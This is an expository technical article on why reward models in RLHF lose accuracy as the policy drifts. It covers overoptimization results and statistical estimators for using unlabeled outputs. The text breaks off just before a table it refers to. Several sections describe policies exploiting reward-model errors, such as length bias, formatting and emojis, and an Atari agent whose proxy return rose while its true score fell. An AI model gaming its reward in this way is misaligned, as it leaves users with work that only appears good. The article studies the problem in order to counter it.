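# Using unlabeled model outputs to keep reward models accurate as the policy changes

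## Why does a reward model lose accuracy when the policy changes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers train a second model on people's choices between pairs of responses. This reward model, also called a preference model, gives any response a score. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. The language model is called the policy, meaning a distribution over responses to a prompt.

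A reward model is trained on human judgments of responses from one version of the policy, but it then scores responses from later versions, which training is meant to make different. This change in the distribution of outputs is called policy drift. Training already generates the later outputs in large numbers, so collecting them takes almost no extra work, but no human has judged them. Researchers have proposed several ways to use these unlabeled outputs to keep the reward model accurate, and how well any of them can work depends on how the model loses accuracy.

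### Three steps and a loss function

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the standard pipeline into three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to imitate example responses, producing the starting policy $\pi_1$. Next, $\pi_1$ generates two responses to each of many prompts, a human annotator picks the better one, and developers train the reward model on these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, starting from $\pi_1$, so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

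Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ with true rewards $r^*$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference in reward matters. A tie gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training replaces the unknown $r^*$ with a model $r_\theta$ and charges it, for each labeled pair, the loss

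$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is near zero when the model puts the winner far ahead. It is 0.69 when the model scores the two equally, which amounts to tossing a coin, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident in the wrong answer.

### Risk belongs to a model and a policy together

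Risk is the expected loss of a model on a stated distribution of inputs and true labels. For a reward model the distribution includes the policy that wrote the responses:

$$L_{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x,\; y_w,\, y_l \,\sim\, \pi}\;\ell(\theta).$$

The average loss on the human-labeled dataset estimates $L_{\pi_1}$. Reinforcement learning at a later step $i$ needs a low $L_{\pi_i}$, but the fitting procedure does not make the two equal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this situation to feedback loops in adaptive data analysis, where earlier estimates determine which data come next. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, also depends on which policy generated the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore warns that a benchmark score can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from the current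 policy's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the mismatch in prediction quality between the distributions of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_i$ the reward-model generalization gap.

Two quite different things could open such a gap. The probability of drawing a given labeled pair is proportional to

$$P(x)\;\pi(y_w \mid x)\;\pi(y_l \mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

Policy drift changes the two middle factors but not the last one, the human preference. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The last factor changes only if people start judging the same pair differently, for example because they have grown tired of bullet points. Old labels are then out of date even for old responses, and collecting more unlabeled text from the policy can't show how people's preferences have changed.

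Covariate shift harms a reward model's accuracy when the model is too simple to fit human preferences everywhere at once, or when its training data held too few examples of the kind of output the policy now produces. If human preferences stay the same and the reward model has captured them for all outputs, the shift does no harm.

A small example shows both. Suppose the responses of $\pi_1$ run from 100 to 200 words, and people prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. After some training, the new policy writes about 400 words, and people prefer the shorter of two responses because they find these responses bloated. People's preferences stayed the same throughout, rising with length up to a point and then falling. Suppose also that the reward model is linear in length, adding 0.02 points per word. For an old pair of 125 and 175 words, it scores the longer response 1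 point higher and so predicts with 73% confidence that a person will choose it. The person does, and the loss is 0.31. For a new pair of 375 and 425 words, it again favors the longer response by 1 point, with the same confidence, but the person chooses the shorter one. The loss is then 1.31, about twice the loss from a 50% prediction.

Collecting more labels on the old responses would not help. A straight line has only one slope, and an upward slope is correct between 100 and 200 words. A line fitted to the 400-word pairs would slope downward and be wrong on the short ones, so the best line depends on which policy produced the responses. Ackermann and colleagues prove more generally that, under drift, standard training can miss the best reward model even with unlimited old labels. A flexible curve could fit both ranges, but the old labels don't determine its shape past 200 words. A curve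 that keeps rising fits them as well as one that turns down at 250. In principle, $\pi_1$ gives a 400-word response some tiny probability, as a language model does for every string of text, but a dataset of realistic size won't contain one.

Length is also a realistic choice of feature. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list it first among the surface patterns that policies exploit for reward, followed by markdown formatting and emojis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that lower-capacity models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a penalty, linear in the length of the final answer, to offset the reward model's bias toward long responses.

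### Training seeks out the errors

Training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both in the same way. The reward model's mistakes on new responses therefore tend to be overestimates, whereas if the policy drifted randomly, some new responses would be overrated and others underrated. In the length example, the policy got to 400 words because the straight line kept giving higher scores to longer responses.

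An early demonstration used Atari games, where the reward model can be checked against the game score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the experiment, which Ibarz and colleagues ran the same year. They froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The agent's return according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

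Text has no objective quality score, and asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the ground truth. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back 10% for validation. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern now called overoptimization.

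Their curves were regular enough to fit with simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which measures how far the policy has moved. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. When they instead drew $n$ responses from the starting policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ were fitted separately for each method. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize more.

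Gao and colleagues also worked out how much of this one could put down to mere noise. If the proxy score is the true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero, then a response with proxy score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When true quality and error have equal variances, half of every gain in score is real, so true quality still rises. Such noise therefore cannot fully explain why the measured gold score fell. An error that grows systematically in the direction the policy is moving, as in the length example, can cause such a drop.

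### Measurements on later policies

The gold score also rises and then falls with newer kinds of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two stories was better. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on Reddit users' votes. In one run, the rewards came from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing a story. The training recipe for that judge had reached 83% agreement with gold on held-out pairs of human-written stories. According to gold, the policy's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated slightly higher, at 542.

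The same experiments show that $L_{\pi_1}$ is a poor guide to how well a judge will work as a source of reward once the policy changes. Judges that reason before answering were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but judges that answer immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was a better source of reward than a later one with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues don't attribute these results to drift alone. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, and the gold judge may itself become unreliable on stories unlike those it was trained on, which is a concern in every gold-model experiment.

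Falling ratings are also only indirect evidence of falling accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy directly by checking the reward model's ranking of pairs drawn from each successive policy, but they did so in a toy problem where the "responses" are points in a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model's accuracy on the current policy's pairs dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first, then got worse. The experiment illustrates the mechanism clearly but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

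The Beam report describes a first training recipe whose quality ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes this as a recurring pattern in which training reward climbs while other evaluations peak and decline. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that judges trained on the current policy's own outputs produced better policies than judges trained on other models' outputs. They also outperformed judges given only instructions and no such training, including a larger model.

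However, drift does not always cause harm. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a frozen judge, calibrated on other models' answers, through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key. Over 25,600 samples per run, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found no significant trend over 310 steps in how well a frozen reward ranked correct answers above wrong ones. That finding covers only the runs that stayed healthy, a selection that favors it. In other runs, where the policy received a continuous score corrected for length bias to varying degrees, performance declined late in training and response length drifted as the policy exploited the remaining bias. Both studies cover short runs on questions with a right answer, but they suggest that the amount of drift matters less than whether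 it leads toward something the reward model overrates.

### Holding the policy near its start

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving. Instead of the reward alone, reinforcement learning maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi}\; r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become. The best policy under this objective takes each response's old probability, multiplies it by $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, and rescales. A small $\beta$ lets scores count for a lot.

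In the length example, suppose response lengths under $\pi_1$ are normally distributed with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 25, so nearly all fall between 100 and 200. At 0.02 points per word, the penalized optimum has the same distribution shifted up by $12.5/\beta$ words. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average response has 175 words, and most responses are still within the range the reward model was trained on. With $\beta = 0.05$, the average is 400 words, well outside that range, and the KL divergence is 50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

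The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. If people would like 250 words best, the cautious setting stops 75 words short. Raychev and colleagues saw a large loss of this kind. In one sweep, cutting the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the start, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

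How far is it safe to go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of human data. In their model true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$, the policy may move by at most $K$ nats, and the dataset holds $M$ comparisons, with $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

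$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A budget $K$ much below the logarithm of the number of comparisons forgoes improvement, and one much above it risks overoptimization. The scaling law closely fitted the experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%. More data raises the budget slowly, since ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats. By this law, the largest dataset, with 300,000 comparisons, would support about 13 nats, but the shift to 400 words uses 50.

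### Fresh labels

Developers usually address this by sampling pairs of outputs from the current policy, having people compare them, and retraining the reward model. They repeat this for as many rounds as they can afford. In the length example, a modest batch of human comparisons between 400-word outputs would be enough to show that the slope is wrong at that length.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of annotators to label preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy had negative gold scores, while the policies from later rounds stayed positive. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds, rather than only the newest, worked best. Gains shrank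 after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Resetting the policy to $\pi_1$ at the start of each round was most reliable, because a policy that had overoptimized was hard to recover.

Ackermann and colleagues describe new human comparisons as expensive and slow to collect, and Huang and colleagues say that even retraining the reward model at every iteration takes too much computation to be practical. Responses are much easier to obtain, because the policy generates them during training. Huang and colleagues' training runs sampled 51,200 responses for a dialogue task and about a million for a summarization task, far more than annotators could read between one update and the next.

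## How can a model's error be estimated from unlabeled data?

Estimating a reward model's expected loss on the current policy's outputs from the old labels and the new, unlabeled text requires further assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the length example, which we can call world A, people prefer longer responses up to a point and shorter ones after that. In a hypothetical world B, people prefer the longer response at every length. Annotators who compare responses of 100 to 200 words choose the longer one in both worlds, so the old labels are identical. The new outputs of about 400 words are also identical, because the policy that writes them learned from the same reward model. But people in the two worlds have opposite preferences between these new outputs. For the pair of 375 and 425 words, the linear reward model's loss is 1.31 in world A, as before, but only 0.31 in world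 B.

A procedure that uses only the old labels and the unlabeled outputs has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must return the same error estimate. An estimate of 0.31 is correct in world B but too low by 1 in world A. The safest estimate is 0.81, which is off by 0.5 in both. Sampling another million outputs would not help, because those would also be the same in both worlds.

Any method that does better must therefore add an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, or a fact from outside the data. The assumption can be wrong. For instance, assuming that preferences continue in a straight line rules out world A, which is the true one in the example. Other methods assume that several models make their errors independently, or that the old responses overlap enough with the new ones for reweighting. One useful outside fact is the share of unlabeled examples in each class. Most research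 on how to use it is about ordinary two-class classification.

### Replacing the missing negatives

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from some labeled positives and a large unlabeled set that contains both positives and negatives, with no labeled negatives. *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) gives the example of land-cover maps, where examples of built-up areas are easy to collect but rural areas are too diverse to label.

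Let $q$ be the share of positives in the target population. For each example, let $\ell_+$ be the classifier's loss if the example is truly positive and $\ell_-$ its loss if the example is truly negative. Writing $\mathbb{E}_P$ and $\mathbb{E}_N$ for averages over positives and negatives, the risk is

$$R = q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_+] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell_-].$$

The second term seems to require labeled negatives. But the unlabeled set is a mixture of the two classes, so treating everything in it as negative gives an average loss of

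$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-] = q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_-] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell_-].$$

Solving this for the term with the negatives and substituting it into the risk gives

$$R = q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_+] - q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_-] + \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-].$$

The right-hand side now involves only labeled positives and unlabeled examples. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives an unbiased risk estimator, meaning one whose expected value equals the risk.

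For example, the error rate of a classifier that marks map tiles as built-up or rural can be estimated without labeling any rural tiles. Suppose 40% of all tiles are built-up. The classifier marks 42% of all tiles as built-up, including 90% of the known built-up tiles. Its correct marks cover 0.9 × 40% = 36% of all tiles, so the other 6% must be rural tiles that it marked wrongly. It also misses 10% of the built-up tiles, which is 4% of all tiles. The total error rate is therefore 6% + 4% = 10%.

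Du Plessis and colleagues first derived a version that requires $\ell_+ + \ell_- = 1$ for every example. A loss that counts errors meets this condition, but the convex losses that are easiest to optimize do not. With the hinge loss, which is one of these, an extra term can push the classifier to label everything positive. In a test on handwritten 0s and 7s, with 90% positives in the unlabeled set, the hinge loss gave an error of 9.92%, against 1.78% for a loss that met the condition. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removes this bias for suitable convex losses by using different loss functions for positive and unlabeled examples.

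This estimate requires knowing $q$. If the map-maker in the example believed that 30% of tiles were built-up, the same observations would give an error rate of 18% instead of 10%. At 50% they would give 2%. A wrong $q$ also harms training. Du Plessis and colleagues show that training fails when the assumed share of positives is half the true share or less, because missed positives then no longer raise the estimated error. Smaller mistakes do less harm when most examples are positive. If the true share is 0.9 and the assumed share is 0.8, training finds the best classifier for a share of 0.875, whereas a true share of 0.4 and an assumed share of 0.3 lead to the best classifier for 0.25.

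*Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) later showed how to estimate the share of positives in the unlabeled set from the positive and unlabeled data alone. The share then no longer has to be known from an outside source, but the estimate requires another assumption, which the review *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) calls irreducibility. Roughly, the negatives must not contain a hidden portion that is distributed just like the positives, because no amount of data could tell that portion apart from real positives.

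The labeled positives must also be a fair sample of the positives in the target population, and the unlabeled set a fair sample of the whole population. The second condition is easy to violate by accident. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that many experiments start with one pool of examples, label some of its positives and treat the remainder as the unlabeled set. If 40% of the pool is positive and half of those positives receive labels, only 25% of the remainder is positive. The estimator is then biased unless its formula accounts for the missing positives.

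How much is the unlabeled set worth? Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a comparison of error bounds for models of limited flexibility. With $n_P$ positives, $n_U$ unlabeled examples and $n_N$ labeled negatives, the unlabeled set gives a tighter bound than the negatives when

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{n_P}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}} < \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{n_N}}.$$

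For $q = 0.5$, 1,000 positives and 50,000 unlabeled examples, the unlabeled set is therefore better than labeled negatives if there are fewer than about 600 of them. An infinite unlabeled set would raise that threshold only to 1,000, because the limited number of positives still adds uncertainty.

### Two unlabeled sets with different mixes

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that, without labels on individual examples, a single unlabeled set is not enough to estimate a classifier's error, even if the set's share of positives is known. Suppose a set is 70% positive and a classifier marks 70% of it as positive. The classifier might be perfect, or it might have marked all of the negatives as positive and missed an equal number of positives, for an error rate of 60%.

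Two unlabeled sets are enough if they have different known shares of positives, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, with $\theta > \theta'$. For any loss $f$, the averages over the two sets are

$$\mathbb{E}_1[f] = \theta\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] + (1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_N[f], \qquad \mathbb{E}_2[f] = \theta'\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] + (1-\theta')\,\mathbb{E}_N[f].$$

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, the average over positives and the average over negatives. Solving them and substituting into the risk gives

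$$R = \mathbb{E}_1[a\,\ell_+ + b\,\ell_-] + \mathbb{E}_2[c\,\ell_- + d\,\ell_+],$$

$$a = \frac{(1-\theta')\,q}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad b = -\frac{\theta'(1-q)}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad c = \frac{\theta(1-q)}{\theta-\theta'}, \quad d = -\frac{(1-\theta)\,q}{\theta-\theta'}.$$

Positive-unlabeled learning is the special case $\theta = 1$, where the first set contains only positives. If the second set is a sample of the target population, then $\theta' = q$ and the coefficients become $q$, $-q$, $1$ and $0$, as before.

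The derivation uses the same $\mathbb{E}_P$ and $\mathbb{E}_N$ for both sets and for the target population, so it assumes that they differ only in their mix of classes, and that a positive example from one set looks like a positive example from the other. Outputs of an old and a new policy would usually violate this assumption. The new policy may write a larger share of good responses, but its good responses also differ from the old ones, for example by being 400 words long instead of 150.

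Even if the assumption holds, all four coefficients have $\theta - \theta'$ in the denominator, so they become very large when the two mixes are similar. The table below shows the effect for a target share of 0.5 and a classifier that is right on 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, so its true error rate is 10%.

| | Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 | Shares of 0.52 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients $a$ and $c$ | 0.875 | 6.5 |
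| Coefficients $b$ and $d$ | −0.375 | −6.0 |
| Standard error with 1,000 examples per set | 2.6 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| Expected estimate if the true shares are 0.01 further apart on each side | 8% | −10% |

With the similar sets, the variance is more than 100 times as large. A million examples per set still brings the standard error below 1 percentage point, and a policy can generate that many. But no sample size corrects the estimate in the last row. If the true shares are 0.53 and 0.47, someone who believes they are 0.52 and 0.48 will estimate an error rate of about minus 10%.

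Misstated shares do much less harm in training. Lu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from sets with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and misstated these shares by up to 20%. The test error stayed between 4.19% and 4.25%, compared with 4.24% for the correct shares. This is largely because, with a target share of one half and a loss for which $\ell_+ + \ell_- = 1$, changing the assumed shares only rescales the estimate. The same classifier still has the lowest estimated error, even though the estimate itself is wrong. The target share for the digits was 0.49, close to one half. The similarity of the sets mattered more, as the error rose from 2.31% with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 to 4.24% with 0.7 and 0.3. The closest pair in their main tests, 0.8 and 0.5, was still much further apart than the 0.52 and 0.48 in the table.

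### Estimates below zero

All of these formulas contain negative weights, which cause problems when training a flexible model to minimize the estimate. In positive-unlabeled learning, the negative term is $-q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_-]$. It lowers the estimate whenever the model becomes more confident that the labeled positives are positive. In expectation, the unlabeled set offsets this because it contains similar positives, and greater confidence that those are positive raises $\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-]$.

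A neural network, however, can memorize the labeled positives. Suppose it scores each of them +10 and every unlabeled example −10. With the logistic loss, $\ell_-$ is about 10 on the labeled positives and almost zero on the unlabeled set. For $q = 0.5$, the estimated risk is about −5. On new data, where the network scores both positives and negatives −10, the true risk is about +5.

Kiryo and colleagues observed this overfitting in a network trained to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on the 100 positives and 50 labeled negatives, but it ended up doing worse.

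Their correction starts from the fact that $\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-] - q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_-]$ stands in for the loss on negatives, which cannot be less than zero. They therefore cut it off there:

$$\tilde R = q\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_P[\ell_+] + \max\big\{0,\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_U[\ell_-] - q\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_P[\ell_-]\big\},$$

where the hats indicate sample averages. In practice, their algorithm checks the difference on each small batch of training data. While it stays above a chosen tolerance, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step. When it falls below, the algorithm takes a step in the direction that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorization.

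Cutting off negative values can only raise the estimate, so the corrected estimator is no longer unbiased and is too high on average. For a fixed classifier, Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. In experiments with 1,000 labeled positives on four datasets, the correction stopped the overfitting. Training with it also beat supervised training with a few hundred labeled negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

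They also gave the method wrong shares, from 20% too low to 20% too high. Shares that were too low did more damage than shares that were too high. On one image dataset, the best result came from a share that was 20% too high. They suggest that an inflated share moves training further from the estimator that overfits, so the error in the share partly offsets the overfitting. Good test accuracy in such a case is not evidence that the estimated risk was right.

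The usual remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not seem to be a substitute. Tang, Lu and colleagues extended the method to many unlabeled sets and more than two classes in *Multi-class Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets with Partial Risk Regularization* (2022), and the estimate again went negative. Neither dropout nor weight decay helped over a wide range of settings, but using the known class shares a second time did. If 70% of a set is positive, a perfect classifier disagrees with the label "positive" on 30% of it, so they added a penalty that keeps the disagreement near 30%. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on the unbiased and non-negative estimators, and describes the same fall below zero.

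### Unbiased estimates that mislead

The cutoff treats a symptom. Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, looked for the cause using complementary labels, which name a class that an example does not belong to. For a picture of a 3, such a label might be "not 7". With ten digits, and complementary labels chosen uniformly at random, the rewritten loss for this label is

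$$-9\,\ell_7 + \sum_{j=0}^{9} \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss if the true digit is $j$. Averaged over the nine labels that the picture could have received, this equals $\ell_3$, the ordinary loss, so the estimator is unbiased. But the picture has only one label. If the model lowers the probability of 7 to one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits, the rewritten loss is about −91, while the ordinary loss is 2.2. The model has learned nothing except that the picture is not a 7.

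Chou and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same models with the same formula but changing how they assigned complementary labels. The estimated risk became strongly negative when each picture kept one fixed complementary label. When they drew a new one for each picture in every pass through the data, the estimate fluctuated but did not stay negative.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over repeated draws of the data. This property suits validation, where the classifier is fixed and one can imagine drawing the data again and again. Training instead repeatedly adjusts the classifier to fit one fixed set of data. The gradients, which tell the optimizer how to change the model, are still correct on average over all possible labels, but for the labels at hand they can point far from the right direction. A biased loss with less variable gradients, such as $-\log(1 - p_7)$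 for the label "not 7", gave better classifiers. Unbiasedness is therefore more useful for checking a trained reward model than for training a new one.

Minimizing an unbiased estimate of the error can produce a useless classifier even when the model is not flexible. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence Data* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) considers pairs of examples known to share a class, each with the probability that a random observer would assign to that match. If most examples are positive and all these probabilities are at least as high as the share of positives, every weight on $\ell_+$ is positive and every weight on $\ell_-$ is negative, so the classifier that minimizes the estimated error labels every example positive.

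### Choosing a model without negatives

Comparing trained models takes less information than measuring the error of one. A common measure of quality is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. Without labeled negatives, one can instead compute the chance that a labeled positive outscores a random unlabeled example. If 40% of the unlabeled examples are positive, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.9 gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 on this proxy. Converting 0.74 back into 0.9 requires knowing the share of positives. Wang and colleagues prove that the classifier with the higher expected proxy also has the higher true AUC, so two classifiers can be ranked without knowing that share.

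They recommend such proxies because many published methods have used labeled negatives to tune their settings or decide when to stop training, even though these methods are meant to work without them. In their benchmark, which tunes all methods under the same rules, no method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

### Pairs with a confidence difference

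Reward models learn from comparisons, and some methods for two-class problems also use information about pairs. Cao and colleagues derive an error estimator from unlabeled pairs, each given with the probability that both members belong to the same class. The estimator divides by the difference between the shares of positives and negatives, so it is undefined when the classes are equally common. This is another case of the two-worlds problem, because swapping the two classes everywhere leaves these probabilities unchanged and, with an even split, the class shares too.

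A confidence difference avoids this because it has a direction. For a pair $(x, x')$, it is the probability that $x'$ is positive minus the probability that $x$ is positive:

$$c(x,x') = P(+ \mid x') - P(+ \mid x).$$

Wang and colleagues' review gives medical diagnosis as an example. Doctors may find it hard to estimate one patient's risk of a disease, but easier to say how much more likely one patient is to have it than another.

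If both members of each pair are independent draws from the target population, the expected value of

$$(q - c)\,\ell_+(x) + (1 - q - c)\,\ell_-(x')$$

equals the risk. To see why, hold $x$ fixed and average over its possible partners. The average partner is positive with probability $q$, so $c$ averages to $q - P(+ \mid x)$, and the weight $q - c$ averages to $P(+ \mid x)$. That is exactly the weight that the loss $\ell_+(x)$ has in the risk. The same argument with $x'$ fixed gives the second term its correct weight. One can also compute the expression with the pair in reverse order. Any weighted average of the two versions is unbiased, and equal weights give the lowest variance.

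This estimator has negative weights too. With $q = 0.4$ and a confidence difference of 0.5, the weight on $\ell_+(x)$ is −0.1. The review therefore recommends a correction like the one by Kiryo and colleagues, which replaces any negative part of the sum with zero or its absolute value. The bias again shrinks exponentially toward zero as the number of pairs grows.

The method still needs the share $q$ and a source of confidence differences. The bound on the classifier's excess risk includes one term proportional to the error in $q$ and another proportional to the average absolute error in the differences. More pairs shrink the other terms but not these two. If a reward model trained on the old policy's outputs supplied the differences for the new ones, its errors on the new outputs, which are what we want to measure, would enter the bound directly.

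## Do these estimators work for preference data?

The estimators for two-class problems rely on class shares, such as the 40% of map tiles that are built-up. To apply them to comparisons, one can treat each pair of responses as an example and call it positive if people prefer the first response. But developers normally show the two responses in random order, because some annotators favor whichever they read first. The first response therefore wins in half of all pairs, whichever policy wrote them.

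For the method with two unlabeled sets, this means shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and the coefficients divide by zero. Positive-unlabeled learning seems better off, since the share $q$ is now known exactly. Suppose the positives are old labeled pairs with the winner placed first, and the unlabeled set holds randomly ordered pairs from the new policy. Let $e$ be the reward model's error rate on the old pairs. On the new ones it must favor the first response half the time, simply because the order is random. The estimated error rate is therefore

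$$0.5\,e - 0.5\,(1-e) + 0.5 = e.$$

This is the old error rate, whatever the new outputs contain. With the logistic loss, the estimate depends on how confident the reward model is on the new pairs, but not on whether the model is right. In the length example, the estimate is 0.31, while the true loss is 1.31.

### Pairing a stronger policy with a weaker one

An obvious fix is to stop randomizing the order of the responses, and instead put the new policy's response first in one set of pairs and the old policy's first in another. If people are known to prefer the new policy's response 70% of the time, the shares of pairs in which the first response is preferred are 0.7 and 0.3, and the coefficients are a manageable 0.875 and −0.375.

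Let $m$ be the fraction of these pairs in which a reward model favors the new policy's response. Inserting this into the estimator gives an estimated error rate of

$$1.75 - 2.5\,m.$$

A perfect reward model has $m = 0.7$ and, correctly, an estimated error of zero. But a model that always favors the new policy's response has an estimated error of −75%, although it is wrong on 30% of the pairs, so training would favor it over the perfect model. Setting the negative parts to zero, as Kiryo and colleagues do, would only make the two models tie. Recognizing which policy wrote a response also doesn't help when both responses come from the new policy.

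The derivation by Lu and colleagues requires that pairs in which the first response wins look alike in both sets. Here the winner comes from the new policy in one set and from the old policy in the other, so a model can learn which policy wrote a response instead of which response is better. The two sets are also the same pairs in opposite orders, and one set is not enough. In the length example, the difference between 400 and 150 words reveals which policy wrote each response. The linear reward model scores the longer response 5 points higher and gets the lowest possible estimate, but it ranks pairs of 400-word responses backwards.

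### Labels that are wrong at a known rate

Unlike a win rate, noisy labels provide information about individual pairs. Suppose a hurried annotator or a cheap model labels the new pairs and picks the wrong response with known probability $\rho$, the same for every pair. Let $\ell$ be the reward model's loss under the true label and $\ell'$ its loss under the opposite label. The expected loss under the noisy labels is then $(1-\rho)\,\ell + \rho\,\ell'$ instead of $\ell$.

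To remove the error, give the loss for the observed label a weight $A$ and the loss for the opposite label a weight $B$. The average over flips equals $\ell$ if

$$(1-\rho)A + \rho B = 1, \qquad \rho A + (1-\rho) B = 0.$$

Solving these two equations gives the corrected loss

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\cdot\text{loss(label)} - \rho\cdot\text{loss(opposite label)}}{1-2\rho}.$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced this correction for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction works the same way for reward models. The table shows the results for pairs in which the reward model scores the better response 1 point higher, so the true loss is 0.31.

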